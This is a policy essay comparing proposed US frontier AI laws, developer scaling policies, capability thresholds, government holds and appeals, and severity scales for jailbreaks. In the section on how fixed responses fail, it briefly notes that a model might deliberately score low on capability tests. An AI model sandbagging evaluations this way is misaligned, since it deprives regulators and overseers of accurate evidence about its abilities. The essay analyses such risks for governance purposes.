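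Training compute is easy to measure before anyone tests a model, but it is a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Training compute also excludes the computing a model uses while it works, which had a large effect on AISI's hacking results. It also would not explain why a government restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5, since both are almost certainly above the European compute threshold.

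According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish such frameworks.

The frameworks contain the capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out a series of safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter precautions at each level. In its account of preparing the third level, Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the biological weapons threshold to be released under the second level. But the model had improved enough on related tests that a later one might soon cross the threshold. Because of these results, the company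 prepared stronger safeguards before there was any public alarm, and used them for Claude Opus 4.

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, which weakened the link between levels and duties. The new version dropped the promise to pause development of more capable models if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic said the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, because tests couldn't settle whether models near them had crossed them. It also argued that pausing alone while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. Both arguments are reasonable, but the change shows how easily a company can withdraw a commitment that only it enforces.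 OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Alarming events have often led people to start writing these rules. CSIS describes the EU scrambling to change its AI Act to cover generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT. LawAI reports that US Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement motivated her to support the Great American AI Act, a draft bill published in June. Its core became the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

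Much of what the rules say depends on numerical thresholds, and small changes in how lawmakers define them can matter a great deal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft, unlike the state laws, didn't require a catastrophe's deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The July bill restored that requirement, with a minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A thousand separate cyberattacks that each caused $2 million in damage could therefore have counted under the June draft but not under the July bill.

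This is evidence that numbers influence regulation, but only weak evidence that evaluation scores do. The numbers in these laws are amounts of compute, money and harm, not results from tests of what a model can do.

### What Congress might require before a model could be blocked

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October and The Next Web summarized.

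| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Private verifiers with a government license | After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | If a model seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency |
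| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no license | After persuading a court that catastrophe is imminent |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, expire after 90 days, and be renewable only on a new finding. Each order would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Trahan has since revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws.

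The definition of catastrophic risk includes a baseline comparison, which for weapons requires that the model provide help "not otherwise publicly available". If Anthropic was right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass itself would not have met this test. Officials could still have argued that the bypass foreseeably gave access to Mythos 5's abilities, but they would have had to make that argument in writing.

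The time limit alone would have changed nothing in June, because Fable 5 was offline for 18 days and a provisional order could last 45. Any benefit would have come from the notice, the stated reasons and the hearing.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December, would require approval for every advanced model, so a model with a quiet launch would get the same scrutiny as one that has alarmed the Treasury. Impressions would have much less influence over which models officials examine, though they could still affect whether a model is approved. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, similarly describes a de facto licensing system, but its rules are unpublished, which leaves its scope unclear. A statute could at least make public which models it covers.

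Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would apply government safety standards before a company used a model internally and before release, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the emergency power is for "a serious and immediate danger" and promises due process.

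Its timetable is a problem. The secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could halt a model without the standards and routine testing meant to inform the decision, much as they did in June. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold before the standards took effect.

Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to block a model, because officials would first have to convince a court. That requirement would probably have prevented the June shutdown, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. But it could leave a truly dangerous model on sale while lawyers prepared the case.

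### Testing, temporary holds and appeals

Both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers. Under FRONTIER, the largest developers would have to retain one, and a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. Officials would then have a source of warnings other than a developer's rivals. But verifiers who depend on a handful of developers for work have a reason not to upset them. To guard against this, FRONTIER would have Congress's auditors report every year on the verifiers' independence.

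The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that one proposed testing requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. An understaffed agency will sometimes let a dangerous model through if developers may release models once a deadline passes, and could delay harmless models for months if developers must wait until testing is finished.

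A reasonable compromise is to impose a short hold and run a baseline comparison during it. METR's measurements take at least one to two weeks, so an initial hold of three weeks would usually be enough to compare a new model with those already available. At the earlier illustrative figure of $50 million a week, a false alarm would cost $150 million, compared with about $320 million for a full 45 days. The agency could extend the hold, but only if it published what it had found and what it still needed to test. Officials should run the comparison before imposing a hold unless the danger could do irreversible damage within days.

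Appeals matter most for long restrictions. FRONTIER would give developers an expedited hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, followed by review in a federal court in Washington. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review, and suggests letting Congress override a restriction. But a court may seldom rule before a short restriction ends. An Anthropic customer sued over the June order on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later. Appeals may help mainly because officials who expect to defend an order in court check their evidence before issuing it.

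Rasser adds that the same process should apply to every developer whose model raises comparable questions. This requirement would be the most useful protection against animosity and uneven alarm. If officials had to run the same comparison on GPT-5.5 before restricting Fable 5, they would have to explain any difference in treatment.

### How fixed responses can fail

Developers can game a threshold. A company might stop training just short of a compute limit and improve the model later, which is presumably why FRONTIER counts substantial modifications toward its total of 10²⁶ operations. The bill would let regulators raise that limit, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, so a small and unusually efficient model could stay under the limit. Capability tests can also be distorted if a company trains a model on the questions or a model deliberately scores low. Keeping the questions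 secret makes it harder to train on them, but outsiders then can't check the results. A government could publish the levels and the duties attached to them while keeping only the questions secret, but the White House has not done this.

Some dangers will also have no test. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 meters across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured around 1,500 people. Astronomers hadn't detected it because it approached from the direction of the Sun, so it never had a Torino rating. An AI law therefore needs some way to act on a danger that nobody has measured. FRONTIER allows this because its emergency orders require a finding of risk rather than a particular score. But this also lets officials act on an impression, so the written reasons and the expiry date matter more in such cases.

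A scale can also seem more exact than it is. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rate software flaws they had already rated in an earlier survey, and 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. CVSS is a mature system with detailed instructions, so the first people to score jailbreaks will probably do no better. It would help to have two teams score each jailbreak separately and publish any disagreement. Using only a few levels would also help, but a borderline case could still have large consequences if one level means a warning and the next means a shutdown. Duties should therefore increase gradually, from sharing information to extra testing, then limited access, and finally a full block.

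The hardest objection to answer is that leaders can ignore the scale. Ridge resisted pressure to raise the terror alert, but another secretary might not have. Anthropic's draft leaves some room for such pressure because people can raise a jailbreak's level at their discretion. A later baseline comparison can lower the calculated score, but an increase made out of alarm might remain. Requiring a signed explanation and an expiry date for each increase would help.

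Legislation can make a severity scale harder to ignore than one in a voluntary framework, but officials could probably still get around it. FRONTIER would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who couldn't meet that standard might still turn to export controls and cite foreign access. Foreign access was reportedly part of the reason for the June order.
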